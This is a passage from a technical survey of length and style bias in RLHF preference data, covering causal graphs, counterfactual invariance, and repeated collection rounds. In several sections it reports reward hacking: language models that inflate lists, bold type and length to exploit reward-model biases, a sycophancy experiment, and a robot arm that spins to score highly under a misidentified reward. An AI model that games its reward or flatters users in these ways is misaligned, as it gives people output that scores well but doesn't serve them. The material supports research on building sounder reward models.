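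The lawyers may not reward each additional word. In the original comparisons, the better answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, and the trend was not significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may respond to which answer is longer more than to how much longer it is. The better answer's quality may also have varied with the gap, hiding a trend.

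A more informative experiment would vary content and length separately. For example, a lawyer could write a list of four points and a list of eight for each task, and a model could write up each list in 700 words and in 1,400. Comparing the two lengths of the same list would estimate the direct effect of length, and comparing the two lists at the same length would estimate the effect of content. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows one way to assign length, although it measured disclosures with an automatic detector, not human preferences. It instructed models to write 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and grouped the results by requested length. Grouping by actual length would have mixed the effect of length with differences between prompts, because some prompts draw longer answers regardless of the instruction.

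### Length in PRISM-X and other human data

In the PRISM-X experiment by Kirk and colleagues, every participant saw four models' first responses to the same prompt. One was an ordinary Llama model. Two were trained further on PRISM ratings, one on everybody's ratings and the other adapted to each participant. The fourth received a description of the participant in its instructions. Each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that the participant chose it by 1.57.

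The models' first responses also differed in length, averaging 262 characters for the model with the description, 306 for the ordinary model and 355 for the two trained ones. If the association with length were entirely causal, these differences alone would produce the odds in the last column below.

| Model | Odds of being chosen, relative to the ordinary model | Odds expected from length alone |
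|---|---|---|
| Adapted to each participant | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| Trained on everybody's ratings | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Given a description | 0.80 | 0.82 |

This rough calculation agrees with the researchers' regressions. When they added length to the regressions, the adapted model kept a significant advantage over the ordinary one, while the advantage of the model trained on everybody's ratings shrank more. The model with the description no longer did significantly worse in participants' choices and rankings. Kirk and colleagues conclude that adapting to individuals has benefits beyond longer text.

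The unadjusted odds are good estimates of total effects, because each participant compared all four models on one prompt with their positions randomised. The adjusted odds need the stronger assumption that nothing else affects both length and choice. That assumption is doubtful here, because the trained models' responses were also more specific, and specificity predicted ratings more strongly than sycophancy or friendliness did, even at equal length. Adjusting for length probably removed some of the advantage the trained models gained by saying more.

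Across whole conversations, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of ranking a model best by only 1.15. This figure is harder to interpret because people may talk longer with a model they already like. When GPT-4o played the part of each participant, it showed a similar association with length. An AI judge can therefore share this human tendency even where it exaggerates others, such as favouring a position on the screen.

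Limiting response length in advance may not prevent confounding by length. The models in the original PRISM study had instructions to stay under 50 words, partly for this reason, yet length still had the strongest association with participants' scores in the analysis by Chen, Zheng and Zhu.

A simpler check is to look only at pairs in which the preferred system didn't write more. *SAGA* (2026) did this for a method of training models in Nordic languages. Native Icelandic speakers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 78% of judgments overall, excluding ties, and in 77% where it was the same length or shorter. For Danish, the figures were 70% and 76%. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the preference, but the check used only 19 Icelandic and 14 Danish pairs, and those pairs may differ from the others in more than length.

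A weak association needs as much care to interpret as a strong one, because it can hide opposing preferences. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report that length and three other simple features each have only weak effects on their own in HH-RLHF, although combinations of them matter. That dataset mixes two tasks, and if people looking for help favoured long answers while people looking for safety favoured short refusals, the two preferences would largely cancel in the average.

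### Choosing a method

The methods fail in different places, which makes it useful to combine them.

| Method | What it must assume | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on human votes (Arena, Scale AI) | Nothing outside the regression affects both length and votes | Very little once the votes exist | It credits length with wins that worked explanations earned |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | The same, for an AI judge's choices | An AI judgment for each of 805 instructions | A developer truncates the weakest answers |
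| Pairs in which the winner is not longer (*SAGA*) | These pairs resemble the rest | No new labels, but most pairs go unused | Too few pairs remain |
| Double rewriting with a reward model (*RATE*) | Side effects are the same in both directions and additive | About $60 for 25,000 reviews | Lengthening adds facts that shortening doesn't remove |
| Double rewriting with human raters | The same, and raters treat rewrites like ordinary answers | At least 1,070 judgments for a margin of three points | Raters choose by length because nothing else differs |
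| Reversing which answer is longer (JudgmentBench) | Only length changes, with equal effects in both directions | About ten hours of lawyers' time, for a margin of fifteen points | The longer version says more, or says it worse |

A developer could run the regression on every batch of labels and have human raters compare rewritten responses from a random sample of the same pairs. Suppose the regression predicts that a response one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time, but raters choose the longer of two rewrites with the same content only 51% of the time. Most of the association would then come from what long responses contain, and a length penalty large enough to cancel the predicted advantage would mostly penalize useful content. If raters also chose the longer rewrite 56% of the time, that would be evidence that people reward length itself, but the developer would still have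 to decide whether they are wrong to do so.

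## Whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text

A developer can train the reward model so that its scores are statistically independent of length, instead of estimating how much value length adds. But the right independence condition depends on how the labels were produced. In some datasets, a person reads two responses and then chooses one. In others, the developer assigns the labels first, then asks a model to write a good answer and a bad one to match.

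### Reading first or labelling first

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) calls data causal if people produced the label from the input, and anticausal if they produced the input from the label. Ordinary preference labels are causal (Y → L). Showing the annotator a worse response might have changed the choice, but editing the recorded choice afterwards wouldn't change either response.

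*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses anticausal data, in which the label causes the text. The researchers gave a language model the same conversation twice, once with a note asking for a harmless reply and once with a note asking for a harmful one. They recorded the reply to the "harmless" note as the winner without anyone judging it. Because the note completely determines the label, we can treat note and label as one variable, L, and draw L → Y, where Y is the text. When an AI judge scores two finished replies instead, the data are causal, just as they are with a human judge.

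Newer projects fix the label in other ways:

- *MUSIC* (2025) asks a model to invent a related instruction and answer that one well. The answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction.
- *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) deletes some requirements from a writing request and uses the response to the reduced request as the loser.
- Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, use the rule described earlier, under which the larger model's response always wins. They acknowledge that the smaller model sometimes writes the better response.

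Labelling first takes little effort and usually produces pairs that clearly differ, whereas a weak AI judge often has to choose between two nearly equal replies. With data from a 7-billion-parameter model, human raters gave the model that Yang and colleagues trained on label-first pairs an average harmlessness score of 5.62, compared with 3.38 for one trained on AI-judged pairs. With data from a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were closer, at 4.71 and 4.29.

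The drawback is that any feature the "bad" instruction changes will predict the losing label. For example, a request with fewer requirements may get a shorter answer, so length would predict the label. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend wording the two instructions almost identically. But changing even one word can affect length if it leads the model to refuse, since a refusal is often shorter than an answer.

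Language models can learn such differences very strongly. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two, which raised its average from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairing responses with three headings each left it almost unchanged, at 6.1. Curci and colleagues found that models trained on pairs labelled by generator did worse on benchmarks than models trained on AI-judged pairs but became much better at telling winners from losers, with a difference in accuracy of about 27%.

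Causal data may also be easier to apply to new responses. In causal data, a response's chance of winning given its text reflects how annotators judge, which need not change when a model starts to write differently. In anticausal data, it reflects how likely the text is to have come from the "good" instruction, which depends on the models and instructions used. Jin and colleagues reviewed about 30 studies of adapting language systems to new kinds of text and found the results consistent with this advantage, but the review covered other language tasks, not preference labels.

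Anticausal data can still be useful. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), pairs labelled by model size improved a model's reasoning about as much as pairs labelled by checking whether the answer was correct. The causal direction matters more when a developer wants to remove the influence of style.

### What an invariant reward must satisfy

Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute, along with whatever it changes in the text, never changes the prediction. For a reward model and length, this means

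r(x, Y(long)) = r(x, Y(short)) for every response.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each response, so Veitch and colleagues derived a consequence of invariance that an analyst can check without the other version. Their graphs treat A as fixed before the response is written, as a decision to write at length would be, so the arrow here runs A → Y.

An invariant reward can depend only on Y*, the part of the response that A doesn't influence. We therefore need to know when Y* is independent of A. Let W be the part of the text that A does influence, U an unrecorded common cause of A and L, and S the selection rule. For a single response judged against a fixed reference answer, the theorem covers three cases:

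- Causal data, with confounding but no selection: r ⊥ A. The paths between Y* and A are Y* → L ← U → A and Y* → L ← W ← A. L is a collider on both, so they stay closed as long as the analyst doesn't condition on the label.
- Causal data, with selection but no confounding: r ⊥ A | L, if the association between A and L is purely spurious. Selection opens the path Y* → L → S ← A, and holding L fixed closes it. Holding L fixed would also open Y* → L ← W ← A, but a purely spurious association means that W has no effect on L, so this path doesn't exist.
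- Anticausal data, with confounding, selection or both: r ⊥ A | L. The paths are Y* ← L ← U → A, Y* ← L → S ← A and Y* ← L → W ← A. Each passes through L, which is not a collider on any of them, so holding L fixed closes them all.

An example shows why the conditions aren't interchangeable. A reward that scores only correctness is invariant to length if changing a response's length never changes whether it is correct. Two invented datasets contain 400 responses each, half of them long and half of them winners.

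In the first dataset, correctness and length are unrelated, and annotators read the responses before choosing. Correct responses win 90% of the time if they are long and 60% if they are short. Incorrect responses win 40% of the time if they are long and 10% if they are short. In the second dataset, the developer set the labels first. 80% of winners and 20% of losers are correct, and the same percentages are long. Within each group, correctness and length are unrelated. The table gives the percentage of long responses and of short responses that are correct.

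| Dataset | All responses: long, short | Winners: long, short | Losers: long, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators read first | 50, 50 | 69, 86 | 14, 31 |
| Developer labelled first | 68, 32 | 80, 80 | 20, 20 |
| Both datasets combined | 59, 41 | 75, 84 | 16, 25 |

In the first dataset, short winners are more often correct because the label L is a collider, so requiring the reward to be independent of length among winners would distort a reward that is already invariant to length. In the second dataset, requiring independence across all responses would distort such a reward.

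Neither condition holds when a developer pools the two datasets. The preference data for *Olmo 3*'s Instruct model, for example, combine pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by an AI judge, and the paper reports that the two kinds bring complementary gains. Jin and colleagues note that researchers also often combine question-answering datasets without regard for their causal direction. A developer can apply the appropriate condition to each part of a mixed dataset only if the records show how each pair got its label.

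If a developer sets the labels first and then has a judge read the pairs and discard some, selection depends on the text. This opens the path Y* → S ← W ← A, and holding the label fixed doesn't close it.

### What happens under the wrong condition

Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews under each condition. In one test, the classifier predicted whether a review gave a high star rating. These data are anticausal because reviewers write the text to explain their rating. They attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the", made the endings correlate with the ratings, and then swapped the endings to see how many predictions changed. Requiring independence given the rating reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. Requiring overall independence reduced it to 2.8% at best, and enforcing that condition strongly made the classifier much less accurate.

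Another experiment tested real differences in wording by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The task was to predict a product's category from its review, which is also anticausal. Requiring overall independence made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no requirement.

### A guarantee for new data

An invariant reward is attractive partly because it may keep working when a spurious correlation changes. Veitch and colleagues prove a version of this for new data that have the same causal graph and the same share of each label as the training data. Only the distribution of the confounder or the selection rule may differ. The invariant predictor with the lowest average error in training then also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor on the new data, if one of these holds:

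- The data are anticausal.
- The data are causal, the association between A and L is purely spurious, and there is no confounding.
- The data are causal, the association is purely spurious, there is no selection, and the confounder adds to the label independently of Y*: L = g(Y*) + h(U) + noise.

Error means either squared error or cross-entropy, which is the loss used to train most reward models. Under either, the best invariant predictor is the average label given Y*, so the proof only needs to show that this average stays the same. In anticausal data, the average follows by Bayes' rule from P(Y* | L), which the graph holds fixed, and P(L), which is the same by assumption. The same argument works for causal data without confounding. With a confounder, the average is g(Y*) plus the average of h(U). The first term doesn't change, and neither does the second, because the overall share of wins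 is the same.

Preference labels don't quite satisfy the last condition, because the Bradley-Terry model adds effects in log-odds instead of probabilities. If one response is better by one point in quality and U adds nothing, it wins σ(1) = 73% of the time. If U raises its log-odds by 2 in half of comparisons and lowers them by 2 in the other half, it wins only (σ(3) + σ(−1))/2 = 61% of the time. U therefore changes the best prediction, although the better response still wins more often. As long as U is independent of quality, a reward model would still rank responses correctly but could get the size of the differences wrong.

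The guarantee also applies only to comparisons among invariant predictors. Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor that uses the attribute can do better on every new dataset, because invariance excludes everything the attribute influences, including useful content. For example, if longer answers are more helpful because they include safety warnings, a reward that is invariant to length in this broad sense can't score answers higher for including them. The invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance if the association is purely spurious and every attribute value in the data occurs with more than one label.

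In the review experiments, an ordinary classifier was trained to predict how many "helpful" votes a review had received. It did worse than chance on data where the correlation between sentiment and votes had changed from negative to strongly positive. Classifiers trained under the matching condition were much more accurate on such data, but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

### From single responses to pairs

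For a pair, the prediction depends on r(x, Y1) − r(x, Y2). If the reward is invariant to length, this difference is too, so it should be independent of the two lengths in unfiltered pairs that annotators judged. In label-first pairs, it should be independent of the lengths given which response the developer assigned to win.

Scores from different prompts aren't comparable, because the pairwise loss doesn't determine each prompt's baseline. A test on the scores of individual responses can therefore miss an effect of length. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, another has answers of 300 and 400, and the reward model gives 0 to the shorter answer and 1 to the longer one for each prompt. If an analyst sorts the answers into those under and over 250 words, each group contains one 0 and one 1, so the scores look independent of length even though the longer answer to each prompt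 scores higher.

The test can also fail in the other direction. Raising every score for the second prompt by the same amount makes even an invariant reward correlate with length, but doesn't change which response to a prompt scores higher. Comparing responses only with others to the same prompt avoids both errors.

### When length and quality share a cause

The theorem assumes that nothing else connects Y* with A. Veitch and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their work, and say that if Y* and A share a cause, their procedure discards more information than necessary. In preference data, the generating model and the prompt are often common causes of both.

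Suppose half the responses come from a strong model and half from a weak one. The strong model's responses are long 70% of the time and correct 90% of the time, and the weak model's are long 30% of the time and correct 50% of the time. Within each model, length and correctness are unrelated. Of the long responses, 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78% are correct, compared with 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62% of the short ones. A reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones is invariant to length but still correlates with it.

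To remove this correlation, the reward model would have to give a 1 to the same share of long and short responses. At 62%, it would have to give a 0 to some correct long responses, and at 78%, it would have to give a 1 to some incorrect short ones. At any share from 62% to 78%, at least 8% of all responses get the wrong score. If the developer instead requires the score to be independent of length within each model's responses, a reward model that scores correctness can meet the requirement without any errors.

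Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a more general rule. If a reward is invariant to A, then

r ⊥ A | Z

for any valid adjustment set Z. Such a set must block every path between A and the reward except the causal ones that start at A, and it must contain nothing that the text affects. For judged pairs, Z may include the prompt and the models but not the label, since the label is an effect of the text. For label-first pairs, the label is a cause of the text and may be needed in Z.

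Conditioning on both the prompt and the model can still be insufficient, because the number of points in a response affects both its length and its completeness. Randomly instructing the model to write a long or a short answer avoids this problem if the analysis conditions on the assigned length rather than the measured length.

### Two conditions tested on reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied these ideas to reward models. Their unconditional variant encourages scores to be independent of the attribute across all responses. Their conditional variant does this separately for chosen and rejected responses. The unconditional variant follows from their graph, in which the text causes the label. They justify the conditional variant on practical grounds, saying that a model's ability to generate chosen responses is usually what matters.

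Their clearest result concerns sycophancy. They wrote prompts in which a user suggests an answer but expresses doubt, and started exactly one response in each pair with "Yes, you are right." That response was the chosen one in 80% of pairs. They then trained reward models on these pairs, used them to train language models, and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt.

| Reward model | Test prompts with sycophantic responses |
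|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional variant | 62.64% |
| Conditional variant | 19.78% |

The causal direction of the data supports the conditional variant better than the practical argument does. Wang and colleagues knew which response would be the chosen one before they added the phrase, so the label causes the phrase (L → A). A reward based on correctness alone would give high scores to 80% of responses with the phrase and 20% of those without it. It would therefore violate the unconditional requirement but satisfy the conditional one. The theorem doesn't predict the size of the improvement, but the two variants rank as one would hope.

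The experiment is weaker as evidence about sycophancy, because the template always had the user suggest the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The result shows that the conditional variant can stop a model from repeating a stock phrase, but not that it makes a model less likely to agree with false claims. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes the measure once as whether any of the 50 responses contain the phrase and once as whether all of them do.

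To study length bias, Wang and colleagues trained on the Alpaca dataset. Both variants gave higher win rates against the starting model than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. When the reward models ranked 50 responses to each prompt, enforcing either condition more strongly moved shorter responses up the ranking. This shows that the bias towards long responses fell, but a reward model that had begun to penalise length would produce the same pattern. A better test would change the length of individual responses, which Wang and colleagues considered very hard.

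The conditional variant has a further weakness on judged data. Suppose every pair contains one long and one short response, and annotators always choose the long one. A reward model that copies them gives every winner a 1 and every loser a 0. Neither length nor score varies among the winners or among the losers, so this reward passes the conditional test despite depending entirely on length, though it would fail the unconditional test.

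Neither variant was consistently better on the other tasks. Wang and colleagues altered review datasets so that mentioning a topic, such as acting or shoe size, was correlated with positive sentiment. On film reviews that mentioned the topic, the unconditional variant averaged 88% accuracy, the ordinary reward model 74% and the conditional variant 58%. On shoe reviews, the conditional variant averaged 82%, the ordinary model 67% and the unconditional variant 65%.

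### Why independence doesn't prove invariance

So far, the argument has run from invariance to independence. A developer who enforces independence hopes that the reverse also holds, and Fawkes and Evans show that it doesn't. In their example, one binary variable affects another. Here, let length be long or short and the reward high or low, and suppose an analyst observes that long and short responses each get a high reward half the time. Among 100 responses, at least two explanations are possible:

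| How the reward depends on length | Fully invariant reward | Fully dependent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low at either length | 50 | 0 |
| High at either length | 50 | 0 |
| High only when long | 0 | 50 |
| High only when short | 0 | 50 |

Under the first explanation, changing a response's length never changes its reward, while under the second it always does. Both produce the same data if length is assigned at random, because the two opposite dependencies in the second explanation cancel out. A reward model could fit the second explanation if it gave higher rewards to long answers for some questions and to short answers for others.

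More generally, let p be the share of low rewards, which is the same for long and short responses, and let λ be the share of responses that would get a low reward at either length. Then

P(same reward at both lengths) = 1 − 2p + 2λ.

The data determine p but only restrict λ to between max(0, 2p − 1) and p. The reward is invariant only if λ equals p, its maximum. When p is 0.5, anywhere from 0% to 100% of the responses could keep their reward. When p is 0.1, at least 80% must keep it, but only because low rewards are rare.

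Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often the outcome would stay the same. Conditioning on more variables can still expose particular failures. For example, if the reward model favours longer explanations and shorter summaries, checking the two kinds of prompt separately would reveal it. But opposite effects can always cancel within the resulting groups.

They also prove that when all the variables are discrete, the only exactly invariant functions in almost all causal models are those that use nothing the attribute affects. If length affects every feature that the reward model can use, the only invariant reward gives every response the same score.

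Developers don't need exact invariance, so this second result is less worrying in practice than it sounds. A reward that changes by a thousandth of a point when a response gets longer isn't invariant, but the change would almost never affect which response wins. The lack of a bound is more serious, because a reward can pass every independence test and still change a lot with length.

### Using independence conditions anyway

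Independence conditions are still useful for detecting failures. If a reward still varies with length after an analyst adjusts for everything the graph requires, either the reward isn't invariant or the graph is wrong. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, for the reasons Fawkes and Evans give.

The conditions can also help in training, even without a guarantee. In the Amazon experiments, enforcing the matching condition made classifiers less sensitive to edits. This may be because models can ignore a feature more easily than they can learn opposite preferences that cancel exactly. That explanation is less reassuring for length, because annotators' preferences about length vary with the prompt, and a reward model could learn that variation from their labels.

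Developers therefore still need to edit some responses and see whether the scores change. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen response to neutralise features such as formatting, verbosity and tone while keeping its content. It leaves the prompt and the rejected response unchanged. The method then records |m − m′|, where m and m′ are the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's reward before and after the edit. It also records whether m′ is negative, which means that the rejected response now scores higher.

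These measurements test the reward model directly and don't require knowing whether the text or the label came first. They do require edits that preserve the content, which is hard to ensure when they change length. *DynaCF* assigns zero sensitivity to any pair for which it has no valid edit. This is a reasonable default in training, but in an evaluation it would make the reward model look most reliable on the pairs that nobody could test. A developer who reports an average should leave those pairs out and say how many there were.

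## Repeated collection from a model that is being trained

Developers usually collect preference labels more than once. After each round of RLHF, they ask annotators to judge responses from the new version of the language model, and train the next reward model on those labels. A reward model that works well on one round of responses can fail on the next, even if the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

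### The graph over rounds

If t is the round and r_t is the reward model trained in that round, the loop unrolls into a chain:

L_t → r_t → M_(t+1) → Y_(t+1) → L_(t+1)

The full graph repeats inside every round. What can stay fixed is how a given annotator reacts to a given text. Much of the rest tends to change:

- How often each style occurs, because training encourages whatever r_t scores highly.
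- How style goes with quality, because a model can learn a style without the content that used to accompany it.
- The annotators, including who they are, what they expect and what instructions they follow.
- The prompts, if annotators write them while talking to the current model (M → X).

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the HH-RLHF paper, describes an early case. Crowdworkers first made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from a starting model. They made another 52,000 after a reward model began picking the best of several candidates, and 22,000 with RLHF-trained models that the researchers updated about weekly for five weeks. The pool of crowdworkers changed during collection. The paper says the quality of their work probably improved, and that using better models may have changed their expectations.

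*Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million comparisons, collected in weekly batches, and notes that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy without labels for the latest model's responses. Over time, annotators rated more pairs as nearly equal. Style can more easily decide these close comparisons, even if annotators' tastes stay the same. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, with reward models trained on all the preference data collected by that point.

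### How length stops being a good sign

Suppose annotators care only about completeness. They choose a complete response over an incomplete one 90% of the time, and otherwise choose at random. In the first round of collection, long responses are usually the complete ones. The reward model detects length but not completeness, so it learns to reward length. Training then leads the language model to write long responses 90% of the time, whether or not the extra length makes them more complete.

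| Out of 100 responses | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Long and complete | 40 | 45 |
| Long and incomplete | 10 | 45 |
| Short and complete | 10 | 5 |
| Short and incomplete | 40 | 5 |
| Chance that a long response beats a short one | 74% | 50% |

In round one, the long response is the only complete one in 64% of long-short pairs and the only incomplete one in 4%, so it wins 0.64 × 90 + 0.32 × 50 + 0.04 × 10 = 74% of the time. In round two, length is unrelated to completeness, so the old reward model does no better than chance on these pairs, even though the annotators judge as before.

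A reward model that could detect completeness would have worked equally well in both rounds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) generalizes this point. If no available reward model can match human preferences exactly, the one that best fits the first round's responses is generally not the best fit for later responses, and more first-round data doesn't help.

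Real reward models lose accuracy between rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Meta's chat apps. Annotators compared how engaging the responses were. The table shows the accuracy of four reward models, each trained on every batch up to the date in the first column.

| Latest training batch | September 2024 | October 2024 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
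|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward model's accuracy is above 71% on every batch it had trained on and below 62% on every later batch. These figures can't separate the effect of new kinds of response from the effects of new prompts or changes in the annotators.

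### Why the round is a confounder

Pooling the rounds mixes these changes. The round T affects the responses through the model (T → M → Y) and can affect the labels through the annotators (T → H → L), so it can be a common cause of both.

Suppose annotators choose the more detailed response 70% of the time in round one but only 50% of the time in round two, because they have grown used to detail. Emojis appear in 10% of round-one pairs and 90% of round-two pairs but don't affect choices in either round. If each round contributes the same number of pairs, the more detailed response wins 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68% of the pooled pairs without emojis and 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52% of those with them. A reward model trained on the pooled pairs could wrongly learn that annotators value detail less in responses with emojis.

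As with prompts, anything about the round that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. If a pair combines a response from an old model with one from a new model, the backdoor path A ← M → Q → L is also open.

Developers sometimes change the annotators' standards on purpose. When version 12 of the Meta model overused emojis, Nie and colleagues adjusted the annotation guidelines and the training data for the next versions. The responses in one round therefore affected the labels in the next through the guidelines. Such a change is meant to make later labels treat emojis differently from earlier ones, so a reward model trained on both will learn a compromise between the two standards.

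Apart from such adjustments, they kept their guidelines steady, and they credit this for the compatibility of their batches. Adding new batches did not noticeably reduce accuracy on old ones. This is some evidence that the batches are compatible, but a large reward model may also stay accurate by distinguishing the rounds by their text and learning different preferences for each.

### Four ways to use earlier rounds

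In the length example, 1,000 random pairs per round would include 500 long-short pairs in round one and 180 in round two. A developer who wants to estimate the current effect of length, which is correctly 50%, has four options.

| Option | Estimated win rate of long responses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pool both rounds | 68% | Averages over relationships that have changed |
| Reweight round one to resemble round two | 50% | Assumes annotators haven't changed, and a few pairs can dominate |
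| Pool, but let the value of length vary by round | 74% in round one, 50% in round two | Needs enough varied data in each round |
| Use only round two | 50% | Uses 180 informative pairs instead of 680 |

**Reweighting.** Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels without collecting new ones. They weight each comparison by how much likelier the current model is to produce its two responses:

w = [π_t(y1 | x) × π_t(y2 | x)] / [π_1(y1 | x) × π_1(y2 | x)],

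where π_t(y | x) is the probability that the round-t model writes y. The full ratio also includes the probability of the prompt and of the annotator's choice, but these cancel because the method assumes that neither has changed. Reweighting can therefore correct for a change in the model's style but not for a change in annotators' standards.

In the example, a pair with a long incomplete response and a short complete one gets a weight of (0.45/0.10) × (0.05/0.10) = 2.25. A pair with a long complete response and a short incomplete one gets only 0.14. The weighted win rate is 50%, as it should be, but 20 of the 500 pairs account for a quarter of the total weight.

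Real weights can be far more uneven. If a new model makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 145 times as likely. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the reward model's extra error. This limit is proportional to the largest weight, so offsetting a doubling of that weight takes roughly four times as many comparisons. Shrinking the weights towards 1 makes them less uneven but introduces some bias. The method trained better models than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

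*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also avoids new labels by adapting the reward model to the current model's responses as training proceeds. This worked better than leaving the reward model unchanged. But making old and new responses look alike to a reward model could hide a real improvement in quality.

A round variable has to change the value placed on each feature, because a constant added for each round would cancel when two responses are compared. This requires overlap between the rounds, which a developer can ensure by having annotators judge the same set of old pairs in every round. If their choices on those pairs change, the annotators or their instructions have changed.

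Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared pooling labels from all rounds with using only the latest ones. They ran four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human annotators and treating its scores as the true measure of quality. After one round, a language model that had drifted far from its starting point (a KL divergence above about 200) scored below zero. After four rounds, the scores stayed positive under every way of combining the data. Pooling did best, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

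Pooling the rounds also gave the reward model more data. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds but kept the training set the same size, the result was only slightly better than using the latest round alone. The simulated annotator never changed its standards, so the experiment leaves out the main reason the round would be a confounder.

The HH-RLHF paper compared a language model trained on 44,000 comparisons from the starting model with one trained on an equally large mixture from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture, so later data can help for reasons other than quantity.

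Discarding old data can also make a model forget. In *Llama 2*, the third version learned only from the second version's best samples and became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best samples from earlier versions fixed this. Those samples were training examples for the language model, not preference labels, but a reward model trained only on recent labels could similarly become worse at judging kinds of responses that no longer appear in them.

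### Rewards that fit held-out data but fail once optimised

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early warning against testing a reward model only on data like its training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they drew a graph with features that affect the true reward, nuisance features that only correlate with them, and noise in the labels. A second version added relevant features that the reward model couldn't observe. They generated preferences from a known reward, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, and then trained simulated robots to maximise the learned rewards.

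One task was to reach a target with a robot arm. The reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly, but the robot trained on it learned to spin its arm and succeeded only 10% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 83% of the time. Under the learned reward, the spinning robot scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the optimisation. Fast movement had correlated slightly with success in the training data, which contained nothing like the spinning.

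Removing the nuisance features greatly improved the performance of the arm but not of a second robot, which fed a patient with a spoon. In its training data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the reward model learned that moving further in that direction was always better. The robot moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head. The spoon's position relative to the mouth does matter, so sorting features into causes and nuisances wouldn't have revealed the mistake. A reward that rises with every extra word is wrong in a similar way if annotators have only seen answers too short to become tedious.

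Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new preferences as the robot arm learned. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low, but the robot still performed poorly. They call this test preliminary, and each round added comparisons involving only ten new attempts, but it shows that collecting new labels doesn't always fix a reward.

### Fresh responses without fresh labels

Language models can exploit a reward model's bias toward formatting in the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that 38.8% of the responses people preferred in Chatbot Arena data contained lists, compared with 31.7% of rejected responses. Bold type appeared in 7.6% of preferred responses and 4.5% of rejected ones.

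They then tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started with 71,600 AI-labelled pairs, removed responses with the formatting being tested, and added pairs in which the formatted version of a response was always labelled as better. Adding 0.7%, or about 500 pairs, raised the reward model's preference for responses with lists over otherwise identical ones without them from 51% to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs for bold type raised its preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%.

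Next, they used a reward model with both biases to train language models. Offline DPO trained once on responses to 60,000 prompts. Online DPO used the same prompts in three rounds of 20,000, with the latest model writing new responses each time. After one round, the online model used about as much bold type and as many lists as the offline model did after all 60,000 prompts, and it used more of both in later rounds. PPO, another online method, also increased formatting more than offline DPO did.

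"Online" here means that the responses were new in each round. The same reward model labelled them every time, so no person could mark them down when the lists became excessive. The experiment shows how quickly, between two rounds of human labelling, a language model can exploit a bias, but not what would happen if people judged each new version of the model.

### Do fresh labels correct errors or entrench tastes?

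The argument for fresh labels is that they cover the responses the model now writes. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) recommends repeatedly sampling pairs from current models and collecting preferences on them, because this explores new responses and reduces the problem of scoring unfamiliar ones. Fresh labels help in the length example because round-two annotators choose long and short responses equally often, so a reward model trained on their labels stops rewarding length.

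It works there because the reward model made a mistake that the annotators didn't share. Suppose instead that annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The reward model learns this preference correctly, the language model writes longer responses, and the next round's annotators again choose the longer one 60% of the time. Fresh labels will stop the growth only when responses become longer than the annotators like, which may be well past the length that helps users most.

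Wolf and colleagues connect repeated RLHF to performative stability. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data collected after its deployment would leave it unchanged. A stable reward model fits the responses it leads the language model to produce, but it can still reproduce every bias of the people who label them.

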